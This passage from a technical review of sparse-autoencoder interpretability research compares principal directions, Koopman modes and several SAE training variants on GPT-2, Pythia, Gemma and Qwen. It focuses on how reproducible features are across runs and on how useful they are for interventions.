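which is the form of a normal matrix. So if A is not normal, at least one principal direction is not an eigenvector.

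The condition number of the eigenvectors, which is 1 when they are orthogonal, was 79 for GPT-2 Small, 38 for Gemma-2-2b and 495 for Qwen3-8B-Base. So the two sets of directions must differ in all three networks.

A system with two coordinates shows by how much. Suppose that

a′ = 0.9a + b + noise and b′ = 0.5b + noise,

where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The matrix A has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5). After many steps the variances settle at values that one more step leaves unchanged:

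- the variance of b satisfies v = 0.25v + 1, so it is 1.33;
- the covariance of a and b satisfies c = 0.45c + 0.5 × 1.33, so it is 1.21;
- the variance of a satisfies w = 0.81w + 1.8 × 1.21 + 1.33 + 1, so it is 23.76.

The leading principal direction of this covariance matrix lies 3 degrees from the a axis and accounts for 95% of the variance. The minor principal direction is perpendicular to it. The eigenvectors of A are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (1, −0.4), with eigenvalue 0.5, and they are 22 degrees apart. The minor principal direction is therefore about 65 degrees from the nearest eigenvector.

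Strengthening the influence of b on a pushes this angle towards 90 degrees. Dhor and Chen calculate that it reaches 89.7 degrees when the condition number is about 500, close to the value for Qwen. In the example, this requires replacing the 1 in the top row with about 100. But the same change moves the leading principal direction closer to an eigenvector, from 3 degrees away to within 0.04 degrees. The angle near 90 degrees applies only to the direction with the least variance, and a method that favours high variance would find the dominant eigenvector almost exactly.

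The example still shows that a direction's variance at one layer can understate its effect on later layers. Raising b by 1 raises a by 1.51 three steps later, about twice the 0.73 that comes from raising a itself by 1, although b varies far less. The minor principal direction accounts for 5% of the current variance but 15% of the variance that the current state can predict three steps ahead. The leading direction accounts for the other 85%, so it remains the better single choice.

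Researchers in fluid mechanics encountered this problem much earlier. *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017) notes that ranking flow patterns by energy, the counterpart of variance, can miss the behaviour of non-normal systems, in which small disturbances can grow greatly before they decay. *Modeling of Transitional Channel Flow Using Balanced Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (2007) found that some dynamically important patterns ranked low by energy in a simulated flow between two walls. Both papers describe a balanced method that also accounts for a pattern's effect on the output. This method needs a model of the later dynamics, which an SAE's loss does not contain.

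### Limits of the theorem

Dhor and Chen state the theorem for a stationary system, in which the covariance stays the same from step to step. They also assume that the inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated from one layer to the next, and that every eigenvalue of A is below 1 in magnitude. Transformers do not fit these assumptions well, because the residual stream grows with depth and some of the fits described earlier have eigenvalues above 1. If a fixed matrix had such an eigenvalue, the variance would grow without limit, so no stationary covariance would exist.

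However, the proof above works for any covariance matrix without these assumptions, because principal directions are always orthogonal and a non-normal matrix never has a full orthogonal set of eigenvectors. The assumptions are needed only to calculate the size of the angle. The same argument applies to any orthogonal set of directions, including a random one, so the theorem establishes nothing specific about variance.

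Another limit is that non-normality, unlike the eigenvalues, depends on the choice of coordinates. If we let s = a + 2.5b in the example, then s′ = 0.9s + noise and b′ = 0.5b + noise. The system has not changed, but its matrix in the coordinates s and b is diagonal and therefore normal. The principal directions still differ from the eigenvectors by 7 degrees because the two noise terms are now correlated. So a condition number of 1 does not guarantee agreement, and a large one is partly a result of the coordinates the researcher chose.

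This is a practical problem for the measured condition numbers because Dhor and Chen whiten their functions before fitting A, rescaling them so that the lifted activations vary about equally in every direction. In those coordinates there are few high-variance directions to contrast with the eigenvectors, as the theorem does. The paper also gives two different condition numbers for the same layer of Qwen and the same number of functions, 495 in one place and 53 in another.

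The theorem also doesn't show which set of directions is more useful, as Dhor and Chen acknowledge. They add that it offers a mechanism for their experiments but doesn't model them literally, because the experiments use principal directions of the raw activations.

### Two tests on GPT-2 Small

The first test used indirect-object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Dhor and Chen measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one on 4,096 such prompts. They then removed sets of directions from the residual stream at layer 9. Koopman modes belong to the lifted activations, so they first mapped these modes back into the stream with a fitted linear map, which reconstructed new activations with a typical relative error of 23%.

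| Directions removed | Preference lost with 8 | Preference lost with 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal directions | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The modes clearly carry relevant information, but removing the principal directions has a much larger effect. This gap is more striking because Dhor and Chen chose the modes that contributed most to this behaviour. However, the principal directions capture the most variance possible for a set of their size, so removing them also disturbs the activations more. Comparing sets that remove equal amounts of variance would show whether the principal directions have a larger effect because they are more relevant to the behaviour or only because they account for more variance.

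The modes also did not match the known parts of the circuit. Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible for this behaviour, including "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Dhor and Chen added modes one by one to cover the directions that these heads write to. With 96 of the 128 modes, the alignment for name movers reached only 0.26, against 0.125 for a random subspace and a target of 0.8. The selected modes were unstable too, with the median agreement of 0.29 between independent samples reported earlier. The poor alignment may therefore be partly due to how badly the data determined these modes.

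The second test measured whether principal directions lose their advantage when predicting activations more layers ahead. Dhor and Chen recorded an activation's coordinates along 8 to 64 directions at one layer and used them to predict the whole activation at a later layer. They scaled the error so that the best possible set of directions scored 0 and a random set scored 1. Principal directions beat Koopman modes by 0.48 one layer ahead and by 0.12 nine layers ahead. They never fell behind, but their lead shrank steadily from every starting layer, so the decline isn't an effect of averaging over different parts of the network.

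This pattern is consistent with principal directions describing how a layer stores its content better than they describe what the network carries forward. But it doesn't show that Koopman modes describe what is carried forward any better. Interventions didn't show a reversal either. When Dhor and Chen removed 32 directions at layer 9 and every later layer, principal directions still had the larger effect, 34% compared with 27% for Koopman modes. When the removal started at earlier layers, either set erased the whole preference, so the results did not distinguish between them.

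The two-coordinate example suggests one reason why the modes never performed best. The direction a component moves along can differ from the measurement that best predicts its future. The dominant eigenvector is (1, 0), so using it as a measurement means recording a alone. That captures 84% of what is predictable three steps ahead, slightly less than the 85% from the leading principal direction. Recording a + 2.5b captures over 99%, because each step multiplies this sum by 0.9 and adds only noise. The sum's coefficients form a left eigenvector of A, while Koopman modes are right eigenvectors. The two coincide for a normal matrix, but here they are 68 degrees apart. If the test recorded coordinates along the modes, as its description suggests, repeating it with left eigenvectors would test the theory more fairly, provided the data determine them well enough.

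### Identifiable and legible objects

Dhor and Chen argue from the theorem and these tests that the identifiable object and the legible object are different. The results support a narrower claim. The theorem distinguishes eigenvectors from principal directions, but it doesn't show that either set is legible. Dhor and Chen prove identifiability at a useful sample size only for the list of eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors need far more data. Principal directions are not especially legible, since one can mix many concepts, just as a neuron can. They are also identifiable, because the covariance matrix determines them up to sign whenever their variances differ.

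The evidence on legibility comes from the circuit test, where the modes did not match attention heads that researchers already understand. This mismatch counts against the modes' legibility, but the test covered only one behaviour in one small network, and nobody scored descriptions of the modes as researchers do for SAE features. The eigenvalues alone do not explain what a network computes, so at least one identifiable object is not legible, but other identifiable decompositions might be. Under the conditions of the sparse-coding theorems, the data determine individual atoms, and the dissociation theorem does not rule out clear meanings for those atoms. The argument about principal directions doesn't apply to them because atoms in an overcomplete dictionary need not be orthogonal.

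Legibility also covers more than one property. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored SAE features separately on how well they captured patterns in the input and on whether they had an understandable effect on the output, and few features scored highly on both. They also steered models by strengthening features to push the output towards a concept, which was two to three times as effective after they discarded features with low output scores.

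### Training on the network's output

If reconstruction error is the wrong objective, one remedy is to train the dictionary on how its reconstructions affect the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the network, and penalised the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities and the resulting ones, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The loss also included an L1 penalty to keep the codes sparse, but no term for reconstructing the activation itself. The network's weights stayed fixed.

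At equal sparsity, the end-to-end SAEs raised the network's prediction loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Near layer 6, for example, an ordinary SAE with 43 active atoms per token raised the loss by 0.228, and an end-to-end SAE with 40 raised it by 0.099. Braun and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs use part of their capacity for features that have little effect on the network's output.

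However, end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different features, whereas ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. The end-to-end reconstructions also led to much larger errors in the activations of later layers, even though the final predictions were close to the original. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce nearly the same output. For instance, if later layers ignore some direction, an atom can have any component along it without affecting the loss. The network may also reach the right output through computations it would not normally perform.

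To prevent this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also penalised errors in the activations of all later layers. It kept most of the improvement in prediction loss, and its features were again similar across seeds. Automatic descriptions of its features were at least as accurate as those for ordinary SAEs. Penalising these errors thus removed much of the ambiguity that training on the output alone had introduced.

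Later work suggests that the features may not need to be very different. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the remaining prediction loss by 20% to 50% and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, except at the sparsest setting. A rank-two correction to the SAE captured more than half of the benefit, so most of the error seems to have a simple common source rather than come from many wrong features. Results on other benchmarks were mixed.

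Lee and Heimersheim tested the atoms by pushing GPT-2's activations along them. Atoms from the pure end-to-end SAE changed the output least, and atoms from the version also trained to reduce errors in later layers did no better than those from ordinary SAEs. This surprised Lee and Heimersheim, who suggest that end-to-end atoms are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones to which the network is less sensitive. The result counts against the simple view that end-to-end training finds the directions with the strongest effect. However, the test used features that were inactive in the text, so it doesn't measure how much the features contribute when they are active.

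### Removing what earlier layers already predict

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep the reconstruction loss but change its target. The residual stream carries much of a layer's activation forward from earlier layers. For each selected layer after the first, they fit a linear map with a constant offset that predicts the layer's activation from that of the previous selected layer. They then train the SAE to reconstruct only the part of the activation that the map does not predict. To rebuild the full activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output.

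Poduval and colleagues tested this method on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. It explained less of the activations' variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (78–86%, against 82–90%), but it preserved the network's predictions better when they replaced all four layers with reconstructions of the original activations. With 320 active atoms per layer, the method's prediction loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the intact network.

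In a harder test, each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had altered. ReSAE did better with 160 or 320 active atoms, but ordinary SAEs did better at the sparsest settings. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active atoms, ReSAE raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 in this test, depending on layer spacing, and ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37.

Poduval and colleagues infer that their method shifts capacity away from content that the network passes along and towards content that the next layer uses. The shift away from passed-along content follows from the design, but the shift towards content that the next layer uses is less certain, because a ReSAE has more to draw on than an ordinary SAE. At layer 18, an ordinary SAE reconstructs the activation from its own k active atoms. A ReSAE reconstruction also uses the codes of the three earlier layers, so up to 4k atoms contribute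 to it, along with three large fitted matrices. It explains less variance despite this extra information, but some of its advantage in prediction may come from that information. Giving ordinary SAEs access to the earlier codes would separate the two explanations.

The benefits of ReSAEs also depend on how the features are used. On Pythia, a few ReSAE features predicted labelled properties of text better than a few ordinary SAE features did, with an accuracy of 0.88 against 0.85 at the sparsest setting. But ordinary SAEs did better in all eight comparisons on spurious-correlation removal, which tests whether deleting features can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute. The network may still use content carried forward from earlier layers, but a dictionary that leaves this content to a linear map has no atoms for it that a researcher could delete at that layer.

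ReSAE also makes the dictionary depend on which layers are selected. What counts as new at layer 18 depends on whether the previous selected layer is 12 or 6, so the same activations can give different targets and probably different features. Poduval and colleagues compared how several spacings affected prediction on Gemma, but did not test whether the features stayed the same across spacings or training seeds.

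## Changes to training that make features more reproducible

Repeating a training run with a new seed shows how much the features vary, but not why. A stronger test is to change one part of training and keep the rest fixed. If agreement between runs changes, that part is a cause of the disagreement. Removing that cause doesn't necessarily bring the features closer to the true ones, because runs can agree on the same wrong features.

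### One direction with most of the variance

Some tokens in a language model, often the first in a text, have massive activations, in which a few coordinates are far larger than all the others. One principal direction can then account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan found that it accounts for 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct a component a·v along a direction v in many ways. It can use a single atom along v with coefficient a. It can also use two atoms, each with coefficient a, that lie 60 degrees from v on opposite sides, because each contributes a/2 along v and their sideways parts cancel. The sideways direction can be any direction perpendicular to v, so different runs can learn different pairs. TopK limits the number of active atoms but not the size of their coefficients, so all these solutions have the same loss.

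The cancellation also makes such atoms look important. Researchers often rank features by setting each one to zero and measuring how much worse the network predicts the next token. Removing one atom of the pair leaves an error of length a, the same as removing both. But when only one is removed, three quarters of the error's squared length is perpendicular to the pair's sum, where it disturbs unrelated content.

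Delisle and Tan found atoms partly aligned with the dominant direction in all ten language models they tested. Each SAE had roughly 40 to 100 of these atoms, about 1% of its live features, and almost none were shared between runs at the usual similarity threshold of 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 27 of 50 features picked at random.

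Their remedy, called bypass, removes each activation's component along the dominant direction, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. They tested it at three layers of Pythia-1.4B with two seeds:

| Layer | Variance along the direction | Top 50 shared: ordinary | Top 50 shared: bypass | All features shared: ordinary | All features shared: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
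| 3 | 94% | 14% | 68% | 30% | 23% |
| 12 | 93% | 8% | 92% | 63% | 62% |
| 23 (final) | 11% | 96% | 92% | 65% | 64% |

Bypass doesn't help at the final layer, which has no dominant direction. This fits the explanation, but removing any direction at all might have helped at the other two layers. Delisle and Tan tested that possibility on crosscoders, SAEs that learn one code for two sets of activations, such as those of layers 12 and 16. Across four such pairs from Pythia-1.4B, bypassing the dominant direction raised sharing among the top 50 from 3–4% to 83–93%, while bypassing a random direction left it at 1–3%. They don't report this control for the SAEs in the table, but in Pythia-160M, removing the first principal direction raised sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 49 more brought no consistent further gain.

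The last two columns of the table show that bypass did not make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. In the image model DINOv2, sharing across all features fell from 29% to 17%, whereas bypassing a random direction barely changed it. Bypass mainly changes which features the importance ranking selects. Leaving atoms that are partly aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking gives much the same gain without retraining. In a larger experiment on Pythia-1.4B, this raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6% to 90%, and bypass raised it to 92%.

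The size of the problem also depends on the measure of importance. Delisle and Tan tried replacing a feature's positive values with other positive values of the same feature, instead of setting the feature to zero. With this measure, 83% of the top 50 features in GPT-2 were shared without the bypass and 85% with it. In Pythia-1.4B, 28% were shared without the bypass and 96% with it, so the instability in that model does not come only from setting features to zero.

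Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective tests the proposed cause more directly. In the example, the L1 norm is 2a for the pair of atoms and a for the single atom, so the penalty favours the single atom. In GPT-2, a penalty weight of 0.3 raised sharing from 6% to 95% for the top 50 features and from 46% to 57% for all features. Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed.

However, the penalty increased the number of partly aligned atoms from 65 to about 1,300 per run, rather than simply replacing them with one aligned atom. The shared proportion rose from 3% to 72%. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring coefficient size is a cause of the instability, but the two-atom example explains only part of what the penalty does.

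The result also helps settle the earlier disagreement about which type of SAE is more stable. Delisle and Tan compared live features in eight models at similar sparsity. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 71–84% of these features across seeds, while TopK SAEs shared 47–67%.

### When the atoms agree but the codes do not

Two SAEs can have the same atoms and still activate different ones on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even with perfect reconstruction. A small version of their construction has four unit-length atoms in a plane, two along the axes and two in the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the two axis atoms, and it is also 0.745 times the sum of the other two. Both codes use two atoms and have no error, so they are equally good under TopK with k = 2.

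They prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms. They don't prove that training finds such dictionaries, so the theorem doesn't establish the paper's opening claim that different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. Adding an L1 penalty would also favor one code over the other in this example, because their L1 norms are 2 and 1.49.

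To rule out such ambiguities, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property, which requires that every sparse code and its reconstruction have similar lengths. Checking all possible sets of atoms is infeasible. Their approximate version considers only sets that the data actually produce, by combining the atoms active for one activation with those active for another. They then prove that two SAEs are nearly identifiable if both meet this condition and several others:

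- The reconstruction error is below a small limit for almost every activation.
- For every atom, some two activations have that atom in common and no other.
- Any two atoms sometimes appear in separate activations that share no atoms.
- The coefficients of each observed set of atoms vary enough to fill a region of positive volume.
- The coefficients are the best possible ones for the atoms that are active.

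Under these conditions, a single reordering with sign flips matches both the dictionaries and the codes, with an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues later formalised the main argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In doing so, they found their original condition on the coefficients was too weak and replaced it with the one above.

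The second condition excludes the hierarchies that cause absorption. If the comma atom is active only when the punctuation atom is, any two activations that share the comma atom also share the punctuation atom.

The limit on reconstruction error is also strict. With 40 active atoms and activations of length one, as in their experiments, the formula allows an error of at most about 0.007, even with the most favourable values for its other constants. Their SAEs for Pythia-160M have typical errors of about 0.4. The properties in the theorem may be worth improving, but the theorem does not guarantee that these SAEs are identifiable.

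### Signed codes, better-separated atoms and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. First, they allowed negative coefficients and kept the k largest in absolute value, so a feature that varies in both directions no longer needs two opposite atoms.

Second, they added a penalty based on the approximate isometry condition. For each activation, it takes the 2k atoms with the largest coefficients and sums each atom's squared inner products with the others. The penalty is the average of these sums. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, training with the penalty lowered it from 0.18 to 0.11, so the selected atoms overlapped little more than random directions would.

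Third, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times:

z_new = AbsTopK(S·z_old + W(x − b)).

AbsTopK is the signed selection rule, W and b are the usual encoder weights and offset, and the learned matrix S adjusts each coefficient based on the others. The earlier example of three vectors in a plane shows why revision can help. For the code (1, 1, 0), inner products followed by ReLU gave only (0.5, 0.5, 0). Encoding what this first estimate does not reconstruct, and adding the result to it, gives (0.75, 0.75, 0). After five passes the estimate is about (0.97, 0.97, 0).

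On synthetic data, the three changes together produced almost perfect agreement between runs. The data had 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. With an ordinary TopK SAE, matched atoms from two runs had a mean similarity of 0.61. The codes had an overlap of 11%, meaning that 11% of the atoms active in either run were active in both. Signed codes raised the two figures to 0.94 and 49%. The isometry penalty made no difference here, probably because random atoms are already well separated. Adding the multistep encoder raised the similarity to 0.999 and the overlap to 99.7%. When the true atoms came in clusters of similar directions, the complete method still reached 0.93 and 87%.

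Some of the gain from signed codes comes from the choice of data. Half of the coefficients were negative, as in Song and colleagues' synthetic test, and this puts an SAE with nonnegative codes at a disadvantage.

The gap between 0.94 for atoms and 49% for codes came from the one-step encoder, although it resembles the ambiguity in the theorem. When Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds atoms one at a time and refits the coefficients after each addition, the overlap rose to 91%. The dictionaries therefore determined the codes quite well.

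On real activations the results were mixed:

| SAE | Pythia-160M: error | Atoms | Codes | DINOv2: error | Atoms | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 39.8% | 0.217 | 0.84 | 51.9% |
| Signed codes | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63.1% | 0.235 | 0.86 | 52.4% |
| With isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 52.6% | 0.237 | 0.85 | 58.5% |
| With multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 37.5% | 0.191 | 0.81 | 35.6% |

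(The error is the mean squared error for activations of length one.)

Signed codes made the atoms more similar across runs in both networks but made reconstruction slightly worse. The isometry penalty increased the overlap of the codes in DINOv2 but reduced it in Pythia. When orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes instead of the SAE's encoder, the penalty increased the overlap in Pythia too, from 40% to 47%. The penalty may therefore have made the codes easier to determine without making the encoder more consistent.

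The multistep encoder gave the best reconstruction and the least agreement in both networks. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main obstacle, and add that the SAEs may be too small. Another possible explanation is that the synthetic data had an exact sparse code for the encoder to find, while real activations may not. In that case, a more flexible encoder could reach a similarly low error with many different dictionaries. Longer training should increase agreement if optimisation is the obstacle, but would do little if many dictionaries fit equally well.

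### Restricting which dictionaries are allowed

Narrowing the range of dictionaries that training can produce is another way to increase agreement between runs. Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka idea by giving atoms a fixed order and requiring the first n atoms, for every n, to reconstruct activations on their own. In the synthetic test described earlier, this SAE came closer to the true atoms than an ordinary SAE did.

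Fixing the order of the atoms removes only a harmless ambiguity. The extra reconstruction requirements do more to make features reproducible, but they can also cause hedging, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Hedging would pull the first atoms in the same wrong direction on every run.

Archetypal SAEs (Fel and colleagues, 2025, as described by Nelson and colleagues) require each atom to be a weighted average of actual activations, which keeps it within the convex hull of the data. Fel and colleagues found that this made dictionaries more similar across runs.

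The restriction can exclude a true feature, though. In the punctuation example, full stops have the activation p and commas have p + c. Every weighted average of these lies on the line between them, so no atom can point along c. Separate runs could agree perfectly and all lack the true comma atom. This matters to someone who wants the factors that the network combines, but not to someone who wants atoms that resemble typical inputs.

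### Invariance across layers

Dhor and Chen conclude that the variation between SAE runs is a structural consequence of the loss, which does not require the features to have an invariant span. Their theorem about the depth spectrum assumes an invariant span, so it generally does not apply to SAE features.

A dictionary that lacks invariance may still be identifiable, because the theorem about eigenvalues only makes invariance a sufficient condition. Sparsity alone can be enough, as in the earlier example with four points on two axes, where the L1 penalty selects the axes whatever the next layer does.

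Invariance would not determine the atoms either, because if one list of functions has an invariant span, so does every other list with the same span. Leask and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs for GPT-2 also count against the explanation, because they agreed closely with each other even though their training loss ignored later layers.

To measure how far SAEs are from invariance, Dhor and Chen used the test described earlier, which predicts 32 SAE features one layer ahead. For the most frequently active features, the error was 64% of the length of the predicted vector on GPT-2 Small, 54% on Gemma-2-2b and 52% on Qwen3-8B-Base. These errors were 2.1 to 3.4 times those for the functions they had chosen for the depth spectrum. They were also higher than the errors for random directions, which were 35%, 45% and 38% on the same models.

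That test also showed that the gap reverses when features are selected by variance. Dhor and Chen had decided in advance that SAEs should do worse than random directions, and random directions worse than their chosen functions, in at least 80% of settings. This ordering held in only 49% of 75 settings. They accept that the gap applies to the selected features, not to SAEs in general. The result also depends on rescaling the features to have equal variance. Without that step, the GPT-2 SAE did slightly better than the chosen functions.

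Dhor and Chen also computed eigenvalues from SAE features on two separate samples of text. In eight of nine layers, these eigenvalues were less reproducible than those from the functions they chose. They used the same SAE for both samples, so the atoms did not change, and the result does not show why training finds different atoms. Dhor and Chen nonetheless equate it with the variation between seeds that other researchers report.

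A penalty for departing from invariance provides a more direct test. Dhor and Chen added one to TopK SAEs with 3,072 atoms on GPT-2, keeping 32 atoms active per token, and trained three seeds at each strength:

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next layer | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Distance between spectra from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
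| Unexplained variance | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| Live features | 77% | 58% |
| Similarity of features across seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |

The penalty made the spectrum more reproducible, reducing the distance by 41%, but it made the features less similar across seeds. If a lack of invariance were the main reason that features vary, the penalty should have made them more similar. Dhor and Chen limit their causal claim to the spectrum and do not recommend the penalty as a way to stabilize features.

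Dead atoms could account for the whole fall in similarity. An atom that learned nothing would have a best-match similarity of only about 0.13 by chance. If the averages include dead atoms at that level, the live atoms had a mean similarity of about 0.64 both with and without the penalty, so the penalty did not change how reproducible they were. At a penalty strength of 10, only 4% of the atoms survived.

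Even the link between invariance and a stable spectrum is uncertain. In ReLU SAEs, the penalty reduced the distance between spectra by 22% although the error in predicting the next layer rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.435.

### Agreement, reconstruction and usefulness

Bypass improved both agreement and reconstruction for the top-ranked features, so these experiments do not show a fixed trade-off between the two. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by 34%. Replacing the network's activations with reconstructions also damaged its predictions 44% less. Qwen was an extreme case because the dominant direction held 99.9% of the variance. An ordinary SAE explained 99.96% of Qwen's total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. In the other models, error outside the dominant direction fell by only 1–5%.

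An L1 penalty can buy agreement cheaply at first, as Delisle and Tan found when they varied its weight on Pythia-1.4B:

| Weight of the penalty | All features shared | Variance outside the dominant direction left unexplained | Active atoms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 22.8% | 64 |
| 1 | 79% | 23.4% | 62 |
| 3 | 88% | 27.3% | 50 |
| 10 | 93% | 53.5% | 8 |

The best weight depends on the setup. A weight of 1 seems a good compromise here, but in a separate GPT-2 experiment with different training settings, a weight of 0.3 left only 53 live features and almost no useful reconstruction. An L1 penalty also favours absorption, so some of the additional agreement may be on merged features.

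The choice of method hardly affects how accurately features predict labelled properties of text. Nelson and colleagues found accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9% for all four SAEs on Pythia-160M, although the SAEs differed greatly in agreement. Delisle and Tan found that bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point when they used 20 features.

Tests that change activations gave more varied results. Among Nelson and colleagues' SAEs, the multistep encoder best preserved Pythia's predictions, with a loss of 3.91 compared with 3.97 for TopK, but it did worst at removing spurious correlations, with a score of 0.29 against 0.38. The SAE with signed codes had the most reproducible features on Pythia, but it preserved predictions slightly worse than TopK and scored lower on both tests that delete features. Deleting a feature by setting it to zero may suit TopK better, because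 zero means the feature is absent in TopK but lies in the middle of a feature's range with signed codes.

The multistep encoder also takes longer to train. Nelson and colleagues put the increase at 10–15%, although their example run took about five hours instead of four. The isometry penalty added almost no training time. Bypass stores one extra coefficient per token, and excluding the partly aligned atoms from a ranking requires no extra training.

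Delisle and Tan also tested whether the top-ranked features could control grammar. They chose five features from the top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject differed in number, which should make the model switch between "is" and "are". The edit also had to leave the answer unchanged when only another noun differed. On Pythia-1.4B, the edit never worked with the ordinary ranking, but it worked 32% of the time after they excluded the partly aligned atoms and 38% of the time with bypass. On Gemma-2-2b, where the ordinary ranking already selected reproducible features, the success rate was 64–65% in every case.

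The edits also transferred between runs. When Delisle and Tan replaced the chosen Pythia features with their closest matches in an SAE trained from another seed, the success rates changed by less than half a percentage point. This makes reproducible features useful for interventions that other researchers need to repeat with their own SAEs, even if those features are not the network's own units.
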